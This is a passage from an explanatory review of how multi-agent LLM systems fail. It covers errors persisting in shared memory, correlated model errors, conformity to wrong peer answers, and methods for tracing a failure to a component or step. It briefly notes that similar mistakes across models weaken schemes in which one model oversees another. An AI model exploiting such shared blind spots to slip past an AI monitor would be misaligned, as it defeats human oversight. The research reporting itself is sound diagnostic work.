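Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ is model k's guess in that round. A positive S suggests synergy, but a negative S is inconclusive because the sum subtracts redundant information once for every model that carries it. A second test measured, for each pair of models, how much their current guesses together revealed about their next guesses, beyond what either guess revealed alone.

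Such scores can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between models within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another rearranged blocks of rounds, which breaks the link between one stretch of play and the next. Riedl also used a baseline of simple programs that each did a fixed binary search and never coordinated.

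The pair test found significant synergy in about 32% of groups, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The group-error test gave weaker evidence. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, although tests that pooled all the groups were significant in every condition.

The instruction to think about others changed how the models coordinated. The guesses of three models together predicted the group's next error only in that condition, but the third model added almost nothing to the best pair's prediction. The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, which Riedl takes to mean that a team needs different contributions and a common aim.

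The conclusions about particular conditions change with the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three size classes instead of two, the pair test with a simple correction for trends over time showed synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third (p = 0.991). With the non-coordinating programs as the baseline, which Riedl considers a stricter comparison, only the third condition showed synergy (p = 0.025). The study also used a single task, which suits the measure unusually well, and did not test whether a group beats one model working alone.

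Four other models gave mixed results. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of games and mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes deliberated endlessly. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it would reread the instructions looking for a whole number between them, failing to account for changes in the other players' guesses. Riedl got around this by telling the models to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

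### How long does an early mistake last?

In the guessing game, the models receive their past guesses as feedback. Components that share a workspace likewise see its earlier entries. A toy model, which does not describe any real system, illustrates how long an early mistake can last.

Each new entry copies a randomly chosen earlier entry with probability c. Otherwise the writer works it out afresh. Suppose the first entry is wrong when it could have been right, and let eₙ be the difference this makes to the expected share of wrong entries once there are n of them. At the start e₁ = 1, because the only entry is wrong. The next entry inherits the difference with probability c, so

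eₙ₊₁ = eₙ × (n + c) / (n + 1)

For large n, this is close to nᶜ⁻¹ divided by a constant between 0.88 and 1. The table shows how much of the initial effect remains.

| Entries so far | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 100 | 11% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 41% |

When writers copy half the time, the effect of the first mistake soon fades as fresh work accumulates. When they copy nine times out of ten, more than half of the effect remains after 1,000 entries, and halving it again would take about a thousand times as many entries. The effect eventually disappears unless writers always copy (c = 1), but few workspaces will last that long.

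An early error also has a larger effect than a late one. With c = 0.9, a wrong first entry raises the expected share of errors after 1,000 entries by 52 percentage points, while a wrong 100th entry raises it by only 0.8. A later entry has fewer successors to influence, and more existing entries dilute its effect.

Copying makes runs differ more from one another, so one workspace can fill with errors while another with the same components stays nearly clean. It does not make errors more common on average. If fresh entries are wrong 10% of the time, the expected share of wrong entries tends towards 10% whatever the value of c.

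### A store that one agent writes to itself

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loop with real models. The store began with ten records about an invented company, for example that a figure was 68.91 million. In the main experiment, nine of the ten records had one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, asked the model a plain question about the figure and added the answer to the store. No records were removed, and the model was not warned that any might be false.

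The experiment used one model at a time, but the model's only memory was the records it was shown, so a team of identical copies taking turns would presumably have filled the store in the same way.

Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs, only 3.6% finished with between about 31% and 51% of their records false, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. Very few runs therefore ended near the average.

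In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, a small early difference led to opposite outcomes. In both, the model began by retrieving eight records, seven of them false. In one run it gave the true figure anyway, and after 150 steps only 7% of the store was false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and the store ended up 99% false. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the state of the store after two steps indicated how the run would end, and the state after 30 steps was no better a guide.

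Like the copying model, this experiment shows the persistence of early entries. The difference is in how the models read. A writer in the copying model takes one old entry at random, so its chance of writing an error rises in a straight line with the share of errors in the store. Chen and colleagues measured the real relationship, the probability of a false answer for each possible number of false records among the eight, and found curves that differed from model to model. In both cases the expected change in the false share f at each step is roughly

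(g(f) − f) / n

where g(f) is the probability that the next entry is false and n is the number of records.

This equation describes the average drift but does not capture what happened in individual runs. For four of the five models, g(f) was lower than f over most of the range, so the store should have drifted towards the truth, but most of their runs ended with the store mostly false. Chen and colleagues have no derivation that explains why the first few steps are so decisive.

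They could still predict how often a store ended up more than half false. They replaced each model with a simple program that gave false answers at the measured rates, ran the loop again and counted the stores that ended up that way.

| Model | Real runs | Rates measured on 3 topics | Rates measured on 44 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 9% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 73% | 40% | 81% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 71% | 52% | 80% |
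| Ministral 8B | 82% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is reasonably close, and it remained close when Chen and colleagues measured the rates on half of the topics and used them to predict the other half. The prediction from three topics was badly wrong for Gemma. A developer could make the same measurement by showing a component mixtures of true and false entries and counting how often it repeats the false ones, but would need more than a handful of topics.

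The timing of corrections can matter more than their number. In one comparison, the software forced 15 of the 150 answers to be true. When these came at the start, 20% of stores ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread out evenly, 40% when they came at the end and 47% with no forced answers. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a repeat with 220 runs per arrangement. A rule that accepted only answers agreeing with the majority of the store made things worse when the store began mostly false, because it rejected the corrections.

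These figures depend on how records are retrieved and how well the models know the subject. When a search tool ranked the records by similarity to the question, it kept returning the same ones, and stores moved even more reliably towards whichever side they had started on. Of the stores that began with one false record in ten, 53% ended mostly false with random retrieval, compared with 3% with ranked retrieval. Models also resisted falsehoods more when they knew the subject. For real capital cities, they repeated a unanimous falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least and 41% for those they knew best. Larger models were also affected, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

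### The same mistake in every copy

Several components may agree on a false entry without having influenced each other. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs because they share weaknesses, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors when they should be judging independently.

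There is good evidence that language models share weaknesses, even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models on one set of benchmarks, and 99.9% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This trend is a problem for anyone who plans to have one strong model check another.

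*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2r)/3. At r = 0.77 that is 0.85, so averaging three models' forecasts removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

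The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison may exaggerate the gap, because events that surprise everyone make all forecasts wrong in the same direction, whether or not the forecasters think alike.

Some shared errors come from how models are run rather than from the models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a single model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no pattern when answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali did not study teams, but components often share parts of their instructions, and those are easier to vary than the model.

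A shared blind spot is not emergent by Riedl and Rosas's criterion, because each copy makes the mistake on its own. Testing one copy would therefore expose it.

### Following the majority

Conformity differs from a shared blind spot because the component would have been right if it had not seen the others' answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions with known answers. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. When the peers had no labels, models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials.

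Group labels changed this rate. The peers were labeled as members of the model's own group in some trials and of a different group in others. The groups were AI and human, different model families, or an arbitrary "Blue" and "Green". Further trials added one peer, the ally, who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group.

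| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The 21.4% is strange because it means a correct answer from an outsider made models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. Even the meaningless colors had an effect. Models followed a wrong majority of the other color in only 4.2% of trials. Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabeled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels.

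The experiment does not show that copies of one model are especially likely to follow each other, because the peers were scripted answers, not live models, and the increase for peers from the model's own family was not statistically significant. *CONCAT* (2026) points out that conformity studies mostly use unanimous or carefully controlled opposition, while real teams produce a mixture of right and wrong answers.

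*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that when peers agreed on an answer, they misled a model that had been right more often than they corrected one that had been wrong. The paper recommends checking peer answers as claims rather than counting them as votes.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which seven agents answered a question over several rounds about whether spiders approach people. Four were right at first, with confidence between 59% and 63%, but the others kept repeating a weak explanation about spiders seeking the nearest cover. By the third round the group had settled on the wrong answer. The first agent, which had initially given the right answer with 63% confidence, now gave the wrong one with 80% confidence.

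A finished workspace can look the same whether the components shared a weakness or followed one another. A developer can distinguish the two by having each component answer before and after it reads the others' entries. If the first answers are already wrong in the same way, the components share a weakness, but if they are right and then change, reading the workspace changed them. Testing for conformity takes only one component and some invented entries, as Soffer and colleagues' scripted peers show.

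### Is "emergent" another word for an untraced bug?

A skeptic could say that engineers call a failure emergent when they haven't found the bug yet, and this is partly true. A single trace of a failed run can be long and confusing, and it is easy to write "the agents' interaction caused it" in an incident report.

The two-bit example shows why the objection is wrong. Anyone who reads the scaffold's code can fully trace the email to a rule that sends it when the bits differ, yet neither bit alone predicts the email. "Untraced" describes what the investigators know, whereas synergy describes how the system works, so a failure can have either property without the other.

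Suppose the contract agent often gets end dates wrong. Its searcher sometimes writes the day first and sometimes the month first, and its planner switches between the same two formats when reading dates. If the searcher writes an end date of 3 May in the workspace as 03/05, and the planner expects the month first, the planner reads it as 5 March. The developer can set the date format each component uses and run all four combinations many times.

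| | Planner reads day first | Planner reads month first |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher writes day first | Correct | Wrong |
| Searcher writes month first | Wrong | Correct |

If the searcher alone were at fault, one row would be wrong whichever planner read the date. Here the errors fall along the diagonal, as in the two-bit example, so the outcome depends on the combination of searcher and planner. This is an ordinary bug, and the fix is to make all the components use the same date format. Changing only the searcher's format would fix the runs with one kind of planner and break the others.

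The repeated runs are essential because, with only one run of each combination, a diagonal pattern would appear one time in eight even if outcomes were right or wrong at random. A single incident fills only one cell of the table, so it can't show that a failure depends on a combination, however odd the trace looks.

Logs from many past runs help, but Riedl and Rosas warn that apparent synergy can come from a cue that all the parts received, from values that persist from one step to the next, or from estimating too much with too little data. They also warn that synergy in recorded data doesn't establish a cause, so a causal claim needs a deliberate change, such as disabling a part or assigning prompts at random. He and Wu made such a change by swapping messages.

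Riedl and Rosas rank evidence by how far it goes, in five levels: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. Most claims that a failure is emergent would not reach the first level. Chen and colleagues get unusually far without measuring synergy. They predict how often a whole store goes bad from how one model reads eight records.

The CoAgent researchers traced the faulty trial copy on the live cluster to a single stale read. The faulty copy was still emergent in the everyday sense, because each agent had done its own task as instructed.

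## Can a failure be traced to one component or one step?

The CoAgent researchers could trace the faulty trial copy to a single stale read partly because they had designed the test and knew where to look. This is harder for someone who has only the log of a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined a formal task in which language models use the log to name the component responsible for the failure and the step where it went wrong. The best methods now name the right component in about 70% of their test logs and the right step in about half. Better methods may raise those scores, but they can't help with failures that have no single cause.

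### What counts as the decisive error

The definition relies on an imagined repair. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the system continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. Several steps may pass this test, and the earliest one counts as the cause:

t* = min {t : correcting step t makes the run succeed}

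The responsible component is the one that acted at step t*.

For the contract agent, t* is the step where the searcher posted that the contract ends in March. If the searcher had posted May instead, the other components would have sent the notice in April, as the company wanted. A more careful checker could also have prevented the failure by refusing to approve a date that nobody had compared with the contract. But the checker acted later, so its step is not t* under the rule.

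The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and their logs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and average 51.6 steps. Experts read each log and recorded which component caused the failure, at which step, and why. Their labels are based on their judgment of what a correction would have done, which they did not test by rerunning the systems.

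### Three ways to read a log

The original study tested three methods. In the simplest, a model receives the whole log and names the component and the step. In another, the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be the error. The third is a binary search, in which the model picks the half of the log it judges to contain the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the component and 14.2% for naming the step.

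The table shows figures from *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) for the harder version of the task, in which the method is not given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Component, short logs | Component, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 53.0% | 52.9% | 14.5% | 2.1% |
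| Step by step | 28.3% | 34.3% | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. Naming the component is easier because a component usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can identify the right component but the wrong step.

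Someone reading a log in order can miss a mistake, because it often looks reasonable until later steps show its effects. A binary search takes only about six decisions for a 50-step log, but one wrong decision discards the half that contains the error.

### ECHO's panel of analysts

Banerjee and colleagues tried to improve on these methods with a system called ECHO. For each step, ECHO prepares a version of the log that becomes less detailed with distance from that step. It keeps the full text of the neighboring steps, the key decisions from two or three steps away, short summaries of those four to six steps away, and only milestones beyond that. ECHO selects these extracts with simple text-matching rules.

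Three analysts then study the log. They all run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ECHO gives each a different role, drawn at random from a set of six. For example, the conservative analyst demands strong evidence, while the skeptical one looks for alternative explanations. Each analyst names a culprit and gives a confidence score. ECHO discards votes with confidence below 0.3 and weights the rest by confidence. It identifies the component and the step in two separate rounds of analysis.

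ECHO identified the right component in 67–69% of logs and the right step in 27–29%, whether or not it saw the correct answer. When its analysts saw the correct answer, considering the component and the step separately rather than together lowered step accuracy on short logs from 46.1% to 28.8%, a loss of about 22 logs. Step accuracy on long logs rose from 23.2% to 28.1%, a gain of about three logs.

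Doubling the panel to six analysts didn't help either, probably because they all shared one model's blind spots.

### The best current scores

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten older methods on newer models. In the rerun, ECHO found the right step in 40% of logs with one model and 44% with another, so better models probably explain a good part of the progress since 2025. Reading the whole log is still a weak way to find the step, even with a strong model.

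Their own method, CoLFA, starts from the final result and works backward, following handoffs between components and distinctive numbers or names that recur. It gives the model detailed records of the linked steps and a brief overview of the rest. With this method, GLM-5.3-Flash reached a step accuracy of 46.7%, compared with 39.1% when it received the full text of every step. CoLFA also used about an eighth as many tokens as ECHO.

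*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores on Who&When. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what later steps did with them, before deciding which step caused the failure. In one log, a component retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another component compared two rankings at step 16, and the system answered at step 19 that five films were in both. The retrieved table was correct, but the comparison had missed a sixth film, *Demon Slayer*. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

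| Method | Model | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| ECHO | GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.4% | 44.0% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA's advantage depends on requiring the exact step. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 found the exact step in only 17.9% of cases when it read the whole log, but came within one step in 46.7%. Perhaps it often found the right place but miscounted or picked an adjacent step. When any answer within three steps counted as correct, whole-log reading scored 68.5% and DeFA 71.7%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole-log reading scored higher, 72.8% to 69.0%. Three steps either way is a generous margin in a nine-step log, but a developer who is going to read the surrounding steps anyway may not need the more elaborate method.

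Attribution is much harder in long runs. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and did not supply the correct answers. Their best accuracy was 23.6% for finding the exact step and 36.2% for coming within five steps of it.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual method.

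### Planted errors are easier to find

Some benchmarks create failures deliberately instead of relying on expert opinion. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run continue to failure. This has produced 12,326 failed runs in which the researchers know where the error is.

Scores on such failures are a poor guide to performance on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and letter sequences they contain. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 text-based failures from Who&When Pro. After training on natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it found the exact step in only 27.1%.

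The natural logs were longer, and the program had only 218 of them to learn from, which explains some of the gap. But the planted errors also seem to leave stylistic clues. When Duan and colleagues removed the question and masked the content words in the Who&When Pro logs, the program still found 86.8% of the errors. In another test, its accuracy was 49.0% on agent frameworks it had not seen in training, while always blaming the last step would have scored 49.4%.

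### AgenTracer tests causes by rerunning

Reading a log can reveal a possible cause, but rerunning the system with one thing changed, known as counterfactual replay, is a more direct test. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label failures automatically and then trained a model on the labels.

For each failed run, an analyzer model receives the log, any error messages and the correct answer. It starts at the first step and proposes a small correction that should not reveal the full solution. The system then reruns everything after that step. If the run still fails, the analyzer moves to the next step. The method treats the first step whose correction makes the run succeed as the decisive error.

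AgenTracer also creates labeled failures from successful runs, using fault injection. It corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step and reruns the steps after it. If the run now fails, it labels that step as the cause. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled failures from six agent frameworks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model based on Qwen3-8B, through reinforcement learning. For an answer in the required format, the reward was

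R = ½ × (1 if the component is right, otherwise 0) + ½ × exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2)

where t̂ is the predicted step and t* is the labeled one. The step part of the reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.61 for a prediction one step away and 0.14 for two steps, so the model gets some credit for coming close.

Without access to the correct answers, AgenTracer-8B identified the right component in about 64% of Who&When logs. It found the right step in 20.7% of the long logs and 37.3% of the short ones, roughly matching Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, which scored 19.0% on the long logs and 38.8% on the short ones. AgenTracer-8B's lead on the long logs was one log out of 58.

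One of its successes resembles the contract case. A system that had to find which region sold the most infant formula in early 2024 gave the wrong answer. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. AgenTracer-8B attributed it to step 2, where a component had retrieved a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this only appeared at step 11.

The labels depend on how much help the analyzer gives. The analyzer has the correct answer, so a slightly too helpful correction could make the run succeed from almost any early step, and the search would stop there. The instruction to make only small corrections reduces this risk, but a system that succeeds after a hint at one step did not necessarily go wrong at that step.

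### A rerun can succeed by luck

A language model's output varies from run to run, so success after a correction doesn't prove that the correction caused it. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and the system avoids it in 30% of reruns from any earlier step, even when the correction made there is useless. A search that starts at step 1, reruns once from each step and stops at the first success would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.7⁹) of stopping before step 10 and identifying a harmless step as the cause. AgenTracer's published algorithm stops at the first success, so it can make this mistake.

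The solution is to compare each correction with a placebo, meaning a rerun that puts the original action back:

effect of step t = P(success after the correction) − P(success after the placebo)

A useless correction at step 3 and its placebo would both succeed 30% of the time, so the measured effect would be zero. At step 10, the placebo restores the real error, so a correction that works would succeed more often than the placebo. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such paired placebos. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a related approach, drawing a new action from the same model and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

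These comparisons need many reruns unless the effect is large. If a correction raises the success rate from 30% to 40%, it takes about 180 reruns with the correction and 180 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

The replay also has to run under the same conditions as the original. The contract agent's supplier database may have changed since February, and a replay that used the real email tool would email the supplier again. The scaffold needs to save each tool's responses during the original run, reuse them in the replay, and simulate any emails. But if the correction leads a component to make a new request, there is no saved response for it.

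Even a reliable replay may find a good repair rather than the original cause. *ReplayRCA* credits a diagnosis for an effective intervention, such as blocking the contract agent's email, even if the intervention doesn't address the earliest cause.

### Experts disagree about the culprit

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single correct label. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and only one expert marked 56.1%.

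The experts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas about how the team should have worked. If a component writes code before searching the web, one expert may see a mistake and another a sensible approach. Replaying the run can show whether a correction would have saved it, but not what the component ought to have done.

The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so these figures probably overstate how much they would disagree about the earliest decisive error. But if Who&When's labels are partly a matter of opinion, some answers scored as wrong may be defensible, and a score of 100% would mean matching particular experts' opinions.

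In and colleagues go too far in concluding that earlier low scores came from flawed benchmarks and not from weak models. The early methods must have been weak too, since the best step accuracy on Who&When has risen from 14.2% to 52.7% with single-culprit labels. Their practical advice is more convincing. They ask several models and rank the steps by how many models mark each one, instead of asking one model for one culprit. Combinations of three models matched the experts' rankings better than any single model asked three times.

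### Two searchers post the wrong date

Disagreement and luck make the decisive error hard to find. Other failures have no decisive error, or have one that depends on an irrelevant detail. Suppose the contract agent has two searchers, A and B. Each looks up the end date without seeing the other's work, opens an outdated copy, and posts March instead of May. What happens next depends on the planner's instructions.

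With cautious instructions, the planner uses the earliest end date posted, because missing a deadline is worse than being early. Either false entry is then enough to cause the early notice. With strict instructions, the planner uses a date only if both searchers have posted it, and otherwise opens the contract. The early notice then requires both false entries.

| A's entry | B's entry | Cautious planner | Strict planner |
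|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | Fails | Fails |
| May | March | Fails | Succeeds |
| March | May | Fails | Succeeds |
| May | May | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Under the cautious planner, correcting A's entry alone doesn't change the outcome because B's is still there, and vice versa. Neither entry is a decisive error, although both are wrong and together they caused the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the earliest decisive error "unique by definition", but this failure has none. A method that has to give an answer will therefore name something that isn't a decisive error.

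The rule might identify the planner as the cause, even though the planner did exactly what it was told and two other components made mistakes. This would happen if the analyzer can replace the planner's action with one that wasn't in its instructions, such as opening the contract, because the run will then succeed.

With the strict planner, correcting either entry repairs the run, so both are decisive errors and the rule attributes the failure to the earlier one. If A posted at 10:00 and B at 10:05, that is A, but it would be B if B had posted first, even though the order made no difference to what happened.

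### Shapley values divide the blame equally

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the blame among the writers instead of assigning it all to one. Each writer's share is the average improvement from correcting its entry, taken over every order in which the entries could be corrected one at a time.

Let v be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, with the corrected entries in brackets. For two writers, A's share is

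φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

The first half covers the order in which A's entry comes first, and the second half covers the order in which it comes second.

| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ | ½ |
| Strict planner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ | ½ |

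Each writer gets one half in both cases, because A and B play identical roles and the shares always add up to the total improvement, which is 1. Equal shares may be a fair way to divide the blame, but the developer can't tell from them whether correcting one entry would be enough or both need correcting.

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) propose listing the minimal repairs instead. A minimal repair is a set of corrections that makes the run succeed and includes none that could be left out. There is one under the cautious planner, {A, B}, and two under the strict planner, {A} and {B}.

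Their method replays each correction alone, then tries pairs from different components whose messages feed into the same later step. They tested it on 90 simulated workflows: 30 with one faulty message, 30 with two that both needed repair, and 30 with two where repairing either was enough. The method correctly listed the minimal repairs for all 90. Replaying one correction at a time missed all 30 cases that needed two. Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley values found those 30 but got the other 60 wrong, because it always returned a pair.

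In another 24 cases, small language models passed each other the results of arithmetic problems. The method was right in all 24, but a model that only read the log missed every case that needed two corrections.

The tests favored the method because the researchers had planted the errors and kept a clean version of each message to restore. The method also requires a record of which messages influenced which. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of those links, the share of correct lists fell from 100% to 55%, which is a strong reason to have the workspace record them. The method also doesn't look for pairs in which one message influenced the other, or for sets of three or more. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a log with 156 steps has 12,090 possible pairs and 620,620 possible triples.

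### Causes that belong to no writer

A failure can also be caused by an omission. Suppose no component opened the current version of the contract. The log has no entry for this omission, so an analyzer can only replace some other action with "open the current contract". The planner, the checker or either searcher could have done that, at many different steps. Applying the rule would then assign the failure to the first component that could have opened the contract, even if checking the version was another component's job. It would be clearer to report the missing check and list the places where it could have happened.

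Scheduler settings can cause a different problem. Suppose the contract really was due to end in March when the planner wrote its plan and the checker approved it. The supplier then agrees to extend the contract to May, and the searcher promptly posts the new date. But the scheduler is set to run the sender as soon as a plan is approved, so the notice goes out before the planner runs again. Every entry was true when it was posted, and every component followed its instructions. The fix is to have the scheduler rerun the planner whenever a date changes.

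Most attribution methods can't trace a failure to the scheduler's rules or to what each component can read. Jin and colleagues, for instance, consider only the models' actions as possible causes. If the scheduler is itself a language model, like the control unit in LbMAS, its choices can appear in the log as steps, and a method can identify them as the cause. If the scheduler is ordinary code, the method has to attribute the failure to one of the components. Hudlická and Lesser's diagnosis program could trace a fault to a sensor's weight because their model of the system included the system's settings. Developers can do something similar by replaying a run with changes to the scheduler's rules and to what each component can read, as well as to the components' actions.

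### Blaming a component and holding people responsible

The "responsible agent" in this research is only the component that acted at the chosen step. Naming it is a claim about what caused the failure and doesn't settle who should answer for it. The searcher can't apologize to the supplier or pay for a canceled contract, and it didn't decide how the system should work.

People made those decisions. A developer chose to show the checker only the plan. An operator may have left the outdated contract in the folder, or turned off a setting that required a person to approve each email. The decisive-error rule would select the searcher in each case, because its false entry came first in the log. Deciding who is responsible requires other information, such as what these people knew, what their jobs required and what they could reasonably have done to prevent the failure.

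Causal findings still matter for that decision. If replays show that the checker would have caught the false date had it been given the contract, the developer will find it hard to argue that the failure was unavoidable. The searcher's error rate matters too. If the searcher opens an outdated file in one of every 50 lookups and the agent manages 500 contracts, the developer should expect about ten wrong dates. If each is investigated separately, investigators could correctly blame the searcher all ten times without mentioning the decision to run the agent with no check on the date.

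## What should the workspace itself record and refuse?

A shared workspace should store enough about each entry for someone to find out later where it came from and what other components built on it. It can also refuse some bad entries before any component reads them.

### What to store with each entry

The record of where an entry came from, and which earlier entries it was based on, is its provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats provenance as a graph. The points in the graph are the things that a run uses or produces and the steps that produce them, and the links show how they are related. For a shared workspace, six pieces of information are worth storing with every entry:

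- the writer, including which model and instructions it was running on
- the time of writing
- a version number, which goes up whenever someone changes the entry
- the sources the writer used, with the version of each
- the later readers, meaning every component that received the entry, and when
- any earlier entry that this one replaces.

The workspace should record the version of each source, which is easy to leave out. An entry that cites only "the supplier contract" looks well supported even if the contract agent's searcher used an old version. If the entry cites version 1 and the file is now at version 2, anyone can see that the searcher used an old version without reading the contract.

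### Finding everything that rests on the March date

The table shows what the contract agent's workspace might hold after the early notice went out. Suppose the planner also used the March date in a budget forecast.

| Entry | Writer and time | Sources | Later readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract ends in March | Searcher, 8 January, 10:00 | Contract file, version 1 | Planner |
| 2. Supplier's email address | Searcher, 8 January, 10:01 | Supplier list, version 6 | Planner |
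| 3. Plan to send notice in February | Planner, 8 January, 10:05 | Entries 1 and 2 | Checker |
| 4. Approved plan | Checker, 8 January, 10:08 | Entry 3 | Sender |
| 5. Forecast with no payments after March | Planner, 8 January, 10:12 | Entry 1 | None |
| 6. Notice sent | Sender, 10 February, 09:00 | Entry 4 | None |

The sources column gives this graph:

```
Contract file, v1  →  1. March date  →  3. Plan  →  4. Approval  →  6. Notice sent
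                      1. March date  →  5. Forecast
Supplier list, v6  →  2. Address     →  3. Plan
```

On 12 February someone posts entry 7, which replaces entry 1 and records that the contract ends in May. The software can now mark entry 1, then mark every entry that lists a marked entry as a source, repeating this second step until it finds no more entries to mark. The first pass marks the plan and the forecast, the second marks the approval, and the third marks the notice. The supplier's address stays unmarked because it does not depend on the date.

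A marked entry needs checking, but it may be right even if it used a false source. The search also finds the forecast, which an investigator starting from the email would probably have missed.

A reader can trace the links back from the notice to the two files at the left in a few steps. One of them was out of date when the searcher used it, so it is a likely source of the error.

### A recorded read is weaker than it looks

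Either the planner or the scaffold can fill in the sources column. If the planner lists its own sources, it may forget one or cite one that it did not use. The scaffold can record everything it put in the planner's prompt, but if the prompt held 40 entries, the plan will appear to depend on all 40. A developer can store both lists, as long as the record shows whether each link came from the planner or the scaffold.

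A record that the planner read entry 1 doesn't prove that the entry influenced it. The planner may have taken the March date from an old email instead. The way to find out is to replay the run with entry 1 changed, which is called counterfactual replay. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls a link a "candidate" when it shows only that content could have flowed from one item to another.

Showing that an entry influenced an action doesn't prove that the entry supports it either. The survey gives the example of a false memory item that causes an action while supporting nothing. Entry 1 certainly shaped the notice, but it gave the company no good reason to send it.

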